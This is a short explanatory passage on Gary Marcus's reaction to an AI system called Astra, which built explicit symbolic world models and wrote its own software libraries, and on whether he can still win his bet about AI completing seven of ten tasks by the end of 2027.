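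Marcus called Astra a genuine advance, according to a passage quoted by the forum user gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*. He also felt vindicated, because Astra had built explicit symbolic models of the world, and he had spent nearly a decade urging developers to use them. Forrester reports that Astra wrote its own software libraries while playing. If a language model can learn to build such models itself, Marcus was right that they were missing, but developers may be able to add them without replacing language models. In December 2025 he had still called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He could still win the bet if AI manages seven of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, even though that would be very rapid progress from approximately zero.
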